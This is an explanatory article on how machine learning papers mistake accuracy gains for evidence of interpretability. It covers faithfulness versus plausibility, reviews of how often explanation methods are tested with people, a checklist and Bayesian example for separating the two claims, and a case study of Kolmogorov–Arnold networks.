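# Conflating performance gains with interpretability gains in machine learning research

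## Accuracy and interpretability as separate claims

A machine learning model learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a loan application into a risk score. Researchers judge such models on performance and interpretability. Performance is how well a model does its task, measured by accuracy, error or loss (a numerical penalty for wrong outputs) on data outside its training set. Interpretability is the degree to which a stated group of people can understand how the model reaches its outputs. Many papers report progress on both. For example, *MonoQPM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, has a subtitle ending "Inherent Interpretability and Predictive Performance". Claiming both is legitimate, but using evidence for one to support the other is a problem.

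An invented abstract shows how easily this happens:

> We present a neural network that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Every prediction passes through twenty named factors, such as "poor kidney function" and "lives alone". Our network is three points more accurate than a standard one on held-out patients, which confirms that the factors capture the real reasons for readmission. Doctors can rely on the predictions because they can read the factors behind each one.

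The abstract's only measurement is the three-point gain, which its third sentence treats as proof of interpretability. But the gain might come from an extra layer or longer training, and a score on held-out patients does not show whether the factor labelled "poor kidney function" tracks kidney function. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described similar reasoning among researchers who test explanations inside an application and infer that if the system is useful, "it must be somehow interpretable". They thought this was reasonable up to a point, since it at least involved people, but too loose for comparing methods.

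The last sentence of the abstract reverses the inference, using readability as a reason to trust the predictions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a case where this fails. Heat maps over a photograph tend to highlight edges, so the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same. Showing only the map for the correct label leaves readers thinking that both the explanation and the classifier work, even though the maps could look just as good if the classifier were always wrong.

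Reading a model can help people decide whether to trust it. The best-known example is a model of death risk that Caruana and colleagues trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its structure let the researchers inspect the effect of each variable separately, and they found that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had given them aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given those patients low priority. Being able to read the model gave the researchers grounds to distrust it, but only because they inspected it and knew enough medicine to recognize the problem. The abstract above reports no such inspection.

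### The basic terms

A claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies who needs to understand the model and for what purpose. A regression with forty coefficients is interpretable to a hospital statistician who has an afternoon to work through it, but not to a nurse with two minutes at the bedside. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a doctor diagnosing one patient with an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. The two need different information, possibly from the same model.

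A model is interpretable by design when its makers meant its structure to be readable. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a seven-line rule list that Letham, Rudin and colleagues learned from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The list assigns a one-year stroke risk of 58.9% to a patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and 8.7% to a patient over 70 who matches none of the earlier lines. A reader can carry out the model's entire computation by following the list from the top.

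A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Examples include heat maps like the one for the husky, usually called saliency maps, and simple rules fitted to imitate a complicated model.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. Rudin's example is a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both variables correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule may imitate the outputs well and still misdescribe how the first model computes them.

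Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then explains another model's decisions. It is trained to sound like a person giving reasons, and nothing ties those reasons to the decision. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge may take it for the model's real reasoning. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls testing for it an open validation problem.

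Rudin holds that models interpretable by design supply their own explanations, and that these are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified before it is trusted. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside many language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers took these weights for built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking how much of the model the reader can see. The seven lines of the stroke list are the whole model. Attention weights are one visible part of a network whose other parts also shape the output. The same is true of the twenty named factors in the invented abstract, since a reader sees their labels but not how the network computes their values.

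### What papers mean by "interpretable"

Even authors who claim interpretability without appealing to accuracy may mean different things by the word. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and found that "interpretability" covered several distinct properties. He sorted them into forms of transparency, which concern how the model works, and forms of post-hoc explanation, which offer useful information without necessarily revealing the mechanism.

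| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (transparency) | A person can step through the whole model in reasonable time | A linear model with few variables |
| Decomposability (transparency) | Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | A decision-tree node reading "diastolic blood pressure over 150" |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how the training procedure behaves | A proof that training a linear model reaches a unique solution |
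| Text explanation (post-hoc) | A model puts reasons into words | A second model that verbalizes a game-playing program's strategy |
| Visualization (post-hoc) | A picture shows what the model has learned | An image altered to excite chosen units of a network |
| Local explanation (post-hoc) | An account of what matters near one input | A saliency map |
| Explanation by example (post-hoc) | Similar cases stand in for reasons | A tumour shown beside others the model treats as alike |

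Simulatability has since acquired a measurable sense as well: how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Lipton mainly disputed the belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model has algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of variables. If its variables are heavily engineered, as they often must be to match a deep network's accuracy, its parts lose their intuitive meaning. Even a small linear model can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other variables include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A long enough rule list can also be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

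Lipton drew up a separate list of what people want interpretability for: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair or ethical decisions. Trust is the easiest of these to confuse with performance. If trust only means confidence that the model will perform well, then sufficient accuracy provides it without interpretability. Authors who appeal to trust therefore need to mean something else, such as confidence that the model will hold up in cases the test data don't cover. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier may learn to call everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out images.

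Lipton recommended that any claim about interpretability specify a definition. Authors who claim a form of transparency can then show it directly, and those who offer post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations meet it. Few have followed this advice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that only 11% of recent explainability papers at three leading conferences formally defined the objective.

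### Model against data, explanation against model

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well a model *f* captures the real relationships in the data, judged by how closely *f* matches the true outcome *y*. Descriptive accuracy is how well an explanation *g* captures what *f* learned, whether or not what *f* learned is true.

Predictive accuracy can be high while descriptive accuracy is low, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission with one rule, "yes if the patient is over 70", and the rule is right for 55% of patients. It is barely better than a coin toss, but it describes exactly how each prediction is made. Suppose the hospital then switches to a large network that is right for 90% of patients, and an explanation tool reports that blood pressure drives its predictions. An engineer finds that changing the blood pressure readings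 doesn't affect the predictions, but changing the ward code does. The network's predictive accuracy is high, but the explanation's descriptive accuracy is low, and more testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem.

Readers can also be misled by comparing *g* directly with *y*, which tests whether the explanation is plausible given what they already believe about the world. Murdoch and colleagues cite a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow. An unfaithful explanation of that classifier that marks the animal's face looks more plausible than a faithful one that marks the snow.

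The same mistake can be hard to see in numerical results. When the explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, researchers often report its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the original. Suppose a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow) is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a simple rule offered as its explanation agrees with it on 900. The rule could then be right on anywhere from 800 to 1,000 cases. If all 100 disagreements fall on the black box's mistakes, the rule is right every time and is the better predictor, but it misdescribes the black box in exactly the cases that someone looking for the black box's errors would want explained. Even full agreement on outputs would not establish faithfulness, as Rudin's recidivism rule shows.

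Researchers probably use predictive accuracy as a stand-in for descriptive accuracy largely because it is easy to measure and descriptive accuracy is not. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers fall back on a few cherry-picked explanations that seem "reasonable", a kind of evidence that nothing could refute. As a partial solution, they suggest simulation, in which the researcher invents a process, generates plenty of data from it, trains a model and checks whether the explanation recovers the process. Predictive accuracy is useful here because a model that predicts almost perfectly on such data has probably learned at least some of the process, so the researcher can check the explanation against a known answer, which is missing with ordinary data.

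"Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning" (Murdoch et al., 2019) also requires an explanation to be relevant, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor and a biologist may each want something different from the same genomics model. An explanation can describe the model correctly without being useful to any of them.

### Matching the test to the claim

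How, then, should authors test an interpretability claim? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers count the errors the doctors catch. This kind of evaluation costs the most, but it tests the intended use directly.

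Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can replace scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, whether or not that output is correct. They might also identify what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules or non-zero weights, and scores the method on that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still sorts evaluations by these levels and reports that most tests of feature-scoring methods are functionally grounded.

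Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, the evaluation should match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper on reliability that cites only accuracy statistics. The invented abstract describes doctors reading the reasons for a prediction, so the paper should include an experiment with doctors, or at least with people doing a similar task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept better prediction as evidence in a paper on interpretable models if the model is "already proven to be interpretable" through human experiments on that class of model. For example, if experiments have shown that nurses can use rule lists of up to ten lines, a new algorithm that finds more accurate ten-line lists is progress and does not need to be tested with nurses again. The accuracy figure supports the performance claim, and the earlier experiments support the interpretability claim. Those experiments no longer suffice if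 the new method changes what they tested, for instance by lengthening the lists to eighty lines. Accuracy alone does not show that a class of models would pass such experiments. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models and found that task performance did not predict how well people could interpret them.

Usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence, just as accuracy and interpretability do, even at the most demanding level of evaluation, an experiment with real users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that justifies its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and do better at their task. An experiment would rightly find the highlights helpful, but it would be wrong to call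 them faithful, because they have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

### Accounts of why a method works

Papers also include their authors' explanations of why a method scores well. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt objected to several habits in this part of the literature, including presenting speculation as explanation. For instance, Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, and attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". They never specified how to measure that shift, and some later work suggested that their explanation was inaccurate. Meanwhile, other researchers repeated it as well known.

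Authors also credit gains to the wrong component. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom re-examined a series of improvements in language modelling that earlier papers had attributed to new network designs. The gains came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With equal tuning, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

Lipton and Steinhardt included their own papers among the offenders and conceded that strict standards have drawbacks. The breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, combined several techniques without ablations, which remove components one at a time to see what each contributes. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations may not have been worth it. This defence works for a claim about performance,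 because the score is valid whichever component produced it, but it does not work for the hospital network, where the gain is evidence about the twenty named factors only if it came from them.

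## What evidence papers give for interpretability

The invented abstract about hospital readmissions claimed that doctors could read the reasons behind a prediction, but reported no test of that claim. Several teams have reviewed the literature to estimate how many real papers test interpretability with people. Their estimates range from under 1% to 22%, mainly because the teams counted different papers and looked for user studies in different ways.

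### Papers that propose explanation methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. They found the papers by searching titles from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A third of the papers (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few example explanations that look sensible. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%, and a study with human participants in 22%. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers, recruited experts in the field of application.

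Anecdotal evidence is weak partly because it doesn't separate the model's behavior from the explanation's faithfulness. When a heat map for "wolf" highlights the snow, a reader can't tell whether the classifier relied on the snow or the map is wrong. Nauta and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who argue that judging an explanation by how sensible it looks tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness. An accurate classifier is more likely to rely on the animal, so its maps may look better even if the method that produces them is no more faithful.

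Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative tests, 73 tested exactly one property of their explanations, often agreement with what people already believe. For images, researchers commonly measure how much a heat map overlaps with an outline that a person drew around the object. This overlap measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed more recent work, searching abstracts from two editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, held between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify papers mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% claimed a user study, and the same share defined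 the objective formally. Another 4% simulated a user study without people.

These figures describe what the papers claim. The reviewers did not ask the language model to judge the quality of the faithfulness tests, so the 56% may include weak ones. They also compared only 25 of the model's answers with their own and found 88% agreement. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The user-study figure is probably more reliable than this suggests, because a user study is easy to recognize and the share stayed between 9% and 11% at all six conferences.

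A paper that claims only faithfulness does not need a user study, so a low rate of user studies is not always a failing. Ancona and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect over those that reflect the network's behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that claim to be useful to someone, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The low rate matters for papers that, like the invented abstract, claim that a particular group of people can understand or use the explanations.

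### Applied papers and practitioners

Researchers who apply an existing explanation method seem to test it less often than those who invent one. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed papers from 2016 to 2022 that used a model for a practical task and called it explainable. They included only papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, two popular tools that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Of the 187 papers that met their criteria, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations, even though Mainali and Weber counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment, including a case study, as an evaluation.

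Papers in the sample evaluated new explanation methods more often than existing ones. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new method, 16 evaluated it. Of the 138 that relied on SHAP, LIME or a combination of methods, only 19 did. Many researchers may have assumed that a well-known tool needed no further testing. But a tool that works on one model and dataset may fail on another, and feature scores describe only part of how a model reaches its decision. The sample is limited to open-access papers, and only one person reviewed the full texts.

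Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people with experience of explanation methods and focused on the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

| How respondents checked that the explanations were correct | Number out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran checks suited to the problem domain | 13 |
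| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 3 |

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, is mainly a test of plausibility. An expert can say whether a reason makes medical sense, but not whether the model used it. The five respondents who trusted explanations that matched their expectations relied on plausibility without any check. When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Ease of use (18 respondents) and popularity (16) influenced their choice of method more often than rigorous research behind it (10).

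Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Perhaps an explanation can help people find patterns in data even if no one has confirmed that it is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer two other possibilities. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and earlier research found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

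The other nine respondents used only models that were interpretable by design. None reported using a quantitative metric to check correctness, and some pointed out that the model was already interpretable. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this reasonable because such models are faithful by construction. Nauta and colleagues are less ready to accept that argument in papers. They found authors who skipped quantitative evaluation because they considered their architecture inherently interpretable, and responded by citing Lipton's point about size and Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for verification.

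### Why the estimates of human testing differ

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for terms suggesting human evaluation left 253. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

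| Review | Papers counted | How reviewers identified user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus | Keyword search of titles and abstracts, then reading the 253 matches | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Language model answering questions about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Smaller samples from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) and ACL 2025 (language processing) | Language model answering questions about each paper | 19% and 20% |
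| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences | Researchers reading the main text | 22% |

The 0.7% figure is too low because it counts the 18,001 papers that failed the narrower search as having tested nothing with people, although nobody read them. Many authors describe a user study in the body of a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. The search could also miss abstracts that did mention one, because it looked for "human", "user" or a close variant shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so an abstract whose only reference to human testing was "we ran a user study with 60 participants" would not have matched.

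The other reviews confirm that Suh and colleagues' count of 128 papers with user studies is too low. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about 69 such papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% is about 65. These two reviews cover different years and only a few conferences, yet together they contain more papers with user studies than Suh and colleagues found in the whole database. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times Suh and colleagues' count. If all 607 were in the Scopus collection, the share would be at least 3.3%.

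Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Their share is also smaller than the conference figures because they counted all kinds of work on explainable AI. This includes scientific papers that use explanations to discover something about nature, for which they accept that broad human testing is probably unnecessary. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced an explanation method, which most need evaluation.

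The fall from 22% to 11% between the two conference reviews may reflect differences in the conferences and topics covered rather than less careful research. Nauta and colleagues included vision and language conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues also found rates close to 20%. Research topics have also changed. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, was the main subject of 19% of the recent papers, and much of that work makes no claim about ordinary users. A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 20% of papers on explanations at major conferences include a user study.

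### What the user studies leave out

A user study can still be poor evidence. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to real ones. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations.

Suppose nurses who see a model's predictions and explanations identify 80% of the patients who will return to hospital, while nurses working alone identify 70%. The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because the nurses could have done just as well by following an accurate model's predictions. Adding a group that sees only the predictions would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Without that group, researchers can mistake a gain from accuracy for a gain from interpretability,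 even when they test real users.

A placebo control replaces the explanation with a meaningless one of the same form, such as a list of randomly chosen factors. If nurses do equally well with the random list, the benefit came from having something to read or from spending more time on each case, not from information about the model in the explanation.

Suh and colleagues found more basic problems in the 128 studies they read. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge systems meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between the proposed method's explanation and an obviously worse one with grammatical or logical errors. Asking people whether a method is explainable measures how convincing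 its explanations are, and comparing it with a bad alternative makes almost any method look good.

Missing details make it hard to tell whom a result applies to. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user research, lists studies with no data on participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, and others with unclear procedures or unspecified measures. In medicine, *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* reports that few studies test their results for statistical significance, and that this leads to overly optimistic conclusions. Authors also generalize too far. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) gives examples such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", where the evidence showed only what the participants preferred.

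### Accuracy as a substitute for evidence

None of these reviews directly measures how often authors use accuracy as evidence of interpretability. Suh and colleagues come closest. They read 109 papers that had not tested their explanations with people, although their titles or abstracts suggested human evaluation. They observed that such papers "almost universally show results of algorithmic performance", sometimes with a few example outputs. This fits the pattern in the invented abstract, but it is a general remark without a count. It also doesn't distinguish authors who offered the scores as proof of explainability from those who were appropriately reporting how well their system worked.

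Nauta and colleagues left the underlying model's accuracy out of their tally because it does not measure the quality of an explanation. They made an exception for models that serve as their own explanation, such as rule lists, and cited about twenty papers that report predictive performance for such models. The review does not record how many of those papers also presented the score as proof that readers could understand the model.

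Moshkovitz and colleagues asked whether each paper claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact of interpretability, and gave "improving model performance" as an example alongside debugging and finding spurious correlations. The answer was yes for 76% of papers. This question mixes claims about performance with claims about interpretability, because an accuracy gain could count as an impact of interpretability even if nobody had shown that the interpretable part of the method produced it. To measure how often papers conflate the two, reviewers would have to identify each interpretability claim in a paper, record the evidence the paper gives for it, and count the claims supported only by a performance score.

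## Taking a paper's two claims apart

A reader can match a paper's claims with their evidence in a few minutes. The reader lists each claim about the method on its own line and notes beside it the comparison (what the method is supposed to beat), the evidence (what the researchers measured) and the scope (the data, models, readers and tasks that the evidence covers). The reader then marks every place where the evidence for one claim is used to support another.

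The invented abstract on hospital readmissions produces three lines:

| Claim | Comparison | Evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network predicts readmission more accurately | A standard network | Three points higher accuracy on held-out patients | Patients like those in the dataset |
| The twenty factors capture the real reasons for readmission | None | The same three points | None |
| Doctors can rely on the predictions because they can read the factors | None | None | Doctors, with no task specified |

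The claim about the factors gets a mark because it relies on the three-point gain, which is evidence for the paper's other claim. The mark means the claim is untested, not that it is false, so the researchers should either run the missing test or withdraw the claim.

Phrases such as "which confirms", "thanks to" and "because" are good places to check whether a paper uses evidence for one claim to support the other. So are sentences that make both claims at once, such as "our method improves accuracy and interpretability", where a single experiment can seem to support both.

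Each line should also name the exact model it describes. Some papers report the accuracy of a full network but display a simplified copy of it, so they may not contain any single model that is both accurate and readable.

Another check is whether the readable part could have affected the score. Murdoch and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods have no effect on predictive accuracy, because they extract information from a model that is already trained. If a paper presents a new kind of saliency map along with a more accurate classifier, something other than the map improved the accuracy. An explanation can still help indirectly, for instance if an engineer uses it to spot a misleading input and retrains the model without that input. The gain is then some evidence that the explanation was useful to the engineer.

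Readers can assess the two claims separately without assuming that they conflict. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) analyzes, case by case, how every possible relationship between the two can arise.

### Seven common shortcuts

Authors who use evidence for one claim to support another usually rely on an unstated premise. The table lists seven common inferences of this kind and the premise behind each.

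| Shortcut | Hidden premise | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more accurate, so its parts capture what matters | Only a model with the right parts could predict this well | Longer training raises accuracy whatever the parts represent |
| The authors added a readable part and accuracy rose, so the part's meaning caused the rise | A meaningless part of the same size would not have helped | The new part gave the network more parameters |
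| The explanation looks right, so it describes the model | The model reasons as the reader would | The classifier uses the snow, while the map marks the wolf |
| People do better with the explanation, so they understand the model | Understanding is the only way to benefit | People simply accept the predictions of an accurate model |
| An edit based on the explanation works, so the explanation is true | Only a true explanation could have led to a successful edit | Edits in several different places have the same effect |
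| The form is simple or sparse, so people can follow it | Readers understand each part and how the parts combine | A formula has two terms, but each term mixes a hundred laboratory measurements |
| The model is readable, so its accuracy will hold elsewhere | Someone has checked what the model relies on, and it stays the same in new settings | A short rule uses ward codes, and another hospital numbers its wards differently |

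The premises are sometimes true, and authors can often test them, as in the earlier example of nurses and short rule lists. But Lipton complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", and authors are especially tempted to do this when a model's form looks simple.

A paper that combines several shortcuts can seem better supported than it is. Suppose a paper presents a sparse model, a few sensible-looking explanations and an accuracy gain. A method with unfaithful explanations could easily produce all three, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

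### How much an accuracy gain can prove

An accuracy gain can still be some evidence about the readable part of a model. How much depends on how likely the gain would have been if the readable part were meaningless. Take the hypothesis that the meaning of the twenty hospital factors contributes to the network's accuracy. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on a reader's belief in it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

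The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The probabilities below are invented, and the reader starts with a belief of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

| Result | Chance if the meaning contributes | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over a standard network | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
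| No gain over a standard network | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Gain over a placebo control | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| No gain over a placebo control | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |

A gain over a standard network is very weak evidence that the factors' meaning contributes, because extra parameters or better tuning would often produce the same gain even if the factors meant nothing. The placebo control is a network of the same size whose factors were learned from shuffled labels, which removes their meaning. A gain over that network is hard to explain unless the meaning contributes.

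A larger test set would not solve the problem, because it could make the reader more certain that the three-point gain is real, but the calculation already assumes that. Gains on five datasets, if they were independent, would give a combined ratio of about 1.95 and raise the belief from 50% to 66%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because an extra layer that helps on one dataset will probably help on the others, so the increase should be smaller.

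A more sceptical reader who started at 20% would move to 22% after seeing the gain over a standard network, and to 64% after seeing the gain over the placebo control.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real paper, so the calculation is mainly a reason to ask how often the same gain would appear if the readable part were meaningless. Tuning experiments by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom suggest that such a gain could appear often in language modelling. Even a belief of 87.5% would only be about whether the factors' meaning improves the predictions. We would need separate evidence that doctors can understand the factors.

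### The claims for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) suit this procedure because later researchers have tested both claims about them. Ziming Liu, Yixuan Wang and colleagues introduced the networks in *KAN* (2024) and wrote in the abstract that KANs outperform standard networks "in terms of accuracy and interpretability". They added "on small-scale AI + Science tasks" in a later version.

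The standard network in this comparison is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each node in an MLP multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve that the designers chose in advance. A KAN instead has a curve on each connection between nodes, called an edge, and learns the shape of every curve during training. The node only adds:

*y* = *φ*₁(*x*₁) + *φ*₂(*x*₂) + … + *φ*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

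Each *φ* is a function of one number, so a person can plot it. KANs are named after a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which implies that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. For example, the product of two positive numbers *x* and *y* equals exp(log *x* + log *y*), so a KAN can represent it with two logarithm edges that meet at a node, followed by one exponential edge.

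KANs usually store each curve as a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces joined at points on a grid. A finer grid allows more complicated shapes. To turn a trained KAN into a formula, researchers remove the edges that contribute little and replace each remaining curve with a familiar function that fits it, such as a sine or a square.

The paper's claims and evidence fit on three lines:

| Claim | Comparison | Evidence | Scope |
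|---|---|---|---|
| KANs are more accurate | MLPs, some of them much larger | Errors on mathematical functions, physics formulas and differential equations; 81.6% against 78.0% accuracy on a problem about knots | Small scientific problems |
| KANs are easier to interpret | MLPs | Diagrams of trained networks, recovered formulas and an imagined user called Alice | Scientists looking for a formula |
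| Moving the learned curves to the edges produces both advantages | MLPs | The evidence for the other two claims | The same small problems |

Liu and colleagues give separate evidence for accuracy and interpretability in their abstract, rather than simply using the accuracy results as proof of interpretability. But the evidence for both claims is limited. On the physics formulas, KANs and MLPs were comparable on average. On the knot problem, Liu and colleagues also report that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80%, which reduces the KAN's lead from 3.6 points to 1.6. For interpretability, they report no study with people in the main text. Their imagined user, Alice, illustrates how a scientist might work with a KAN, but her example can't show whether real users would get stuck or misread a diagram.

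The accuracy and interpretability claims also partly describe different models. The accurate model is a network of splines, while the most readable result is a formula extracted from it, and the paper's simpler formulas often predict less accurately. The software's download page, PyPI's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, separates the two goals in the same way, recommending a finer grid for accuracy and removing unneeded parts of the network for interpretability. It says the goals can go together or conflict, and advises aiming for "one goal at a time".

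### Testing the accuracy claim

A KAN has more parameters than an MLP with the same number of nodes. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) count 11 learned parameters for a KAN edge with five grid intervals and cubic pieces, and one for an MLP edge. They therefore compared the two kinds of network on 28 datasets, both at equal numbers of parameters and at equal amounts of computation.

| Task | Datasets | KAN average | MLP average |
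|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular and other standard machine learning data (accuracy) | 8 | 85.96% | 86.16% |
| Images (accuracy) | 8 | 77.88% | 85.88% |
| Text (accuracy) | 2 | 79.95% | 80.45% |
| Audio (accuracy) | 2 | 15.49% | 17.74% |
| Mathematical functions (error, lower is better) | 8 | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |

The MLPs had the higher average on every task except mathematical functions, where the KANs' error was about six times lower. Of the MLPs' leads, only the one on images is large, and the audio scores are so low that neither network would be useful. Yu and colleagues reported the best test scores that each kind of network reached during training, which makes both look better than they would on fresh data. On the image tasks, the KANs had at most 16 nodes in a hidden layer, against up to 1,024 for the MLPs, which may have lowered the KANs' scores. These results are still enough to reject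 a general claim that KANs are more accurate, but not the narrower claim about small scientific problems.

Even on mathematical functions, the KANs' advantage depends on how researchers match the networks. KANs did better than MLPs on seven of the eight functions when both had the same number of parameters. With equal computation, they did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the rest, because splines take more computation than the fixed curves in an MLP.

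Yu and colleagues then tested where the remaining advantage came from by replacing the fixed curves in the MLPs with splines. The modified MLPs matched or beat the KANs on mathematical functions, which weakens the claim that moving the curves to the edges made KANs more accurate. Flexible curves seem to have produced most of the gain, and they don't require the arrangement that lets a reader plot a separate curve for each connection. A reader who took the lower error as a sign that this arrangement captures the structure of the functions would have credited the wrong component.

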